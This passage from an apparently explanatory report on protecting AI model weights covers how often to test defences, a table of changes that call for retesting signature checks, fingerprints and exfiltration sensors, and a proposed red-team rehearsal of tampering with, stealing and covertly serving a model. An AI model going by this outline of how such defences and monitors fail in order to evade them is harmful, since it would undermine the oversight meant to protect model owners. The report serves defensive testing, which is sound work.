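NIST requires tests but leaves the schedule to each organisation. myctrl.tools' *SI-4(9) Testing Of Monitoring Tools And Mechanisms* reproduces the requirement to test intrusion monitoring at an "organization-defined frequency", and NIST uses the same wording for exfiltration tests. Both tests are enhancements to basic controls, so an organisation that adopts only the basic controls doesn't have to run them. RAND adapted its SL3 controls from the same NIST catalogue.

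An operator can choose how often to test a defence by deciding how long it could tolerate that defence being broken. If a sensor fails at a random time and the operator tests it every 30 days, the failure goes unnoticed for 15 days on average. A thief could copy most models in far less time. A daily canary test takes little work and reduces the average to half a day.

Some changes justify a new test before the next scheduled one. NIST tells organisations to update their risk assessments after significant changes to a system or its environment, and to scan their systems again when somebody reports a new vulnerability that might affect them. The table applies this principle to the three defences.

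| Change | Test to repeat |
|---|---|
| New signing key, verifier setting or download route | All the signature cases |
| New compiler, GPU type or inference program | The comparison of behaviour before and after compilation |
| New model release | Signature cases with the new files; fingerprint tests with the new model |
| New published attack on the fingerprint | The hostile-host test |
| New sensor rule or network layout | Replayed traffic and simulated thefts |
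| More capable AI attacker | Simulated attacks or a red-team exercise |

### Testing all three together

Each defence can pass its own test and still fail when combined with the others. For example, the verifier may reject an altered file but send the alert to a mailbox that nobody reads. Godinot and colleagues, OPAQUE and AISI don't address this problem, because they tested fingerprints, the release of keys and attackers separately.

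A company could test how the three defences work together by having a red team rehearse the attack on its 140-gigabyte model from start to finish, using a worthless substitute with its own signature and fingerprint. The team would alter a file before conversion, copy the weights to an outside machine, and then offer a modified copy through an API alongside several unrelated models. The people running the fingerprint test shouldn't know which service has the copy.

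The company would record whether the build stopped, how much data left before somebody cut the connection, and whether the fingerprint identified the right service. It would also ask the investigators to identify the account the red team used from the logs alone. If the altered file stops the build and the security team cuts off the red team before it copies the weights, the company should let a second run continue to the end so that the fingerprint is tested too.
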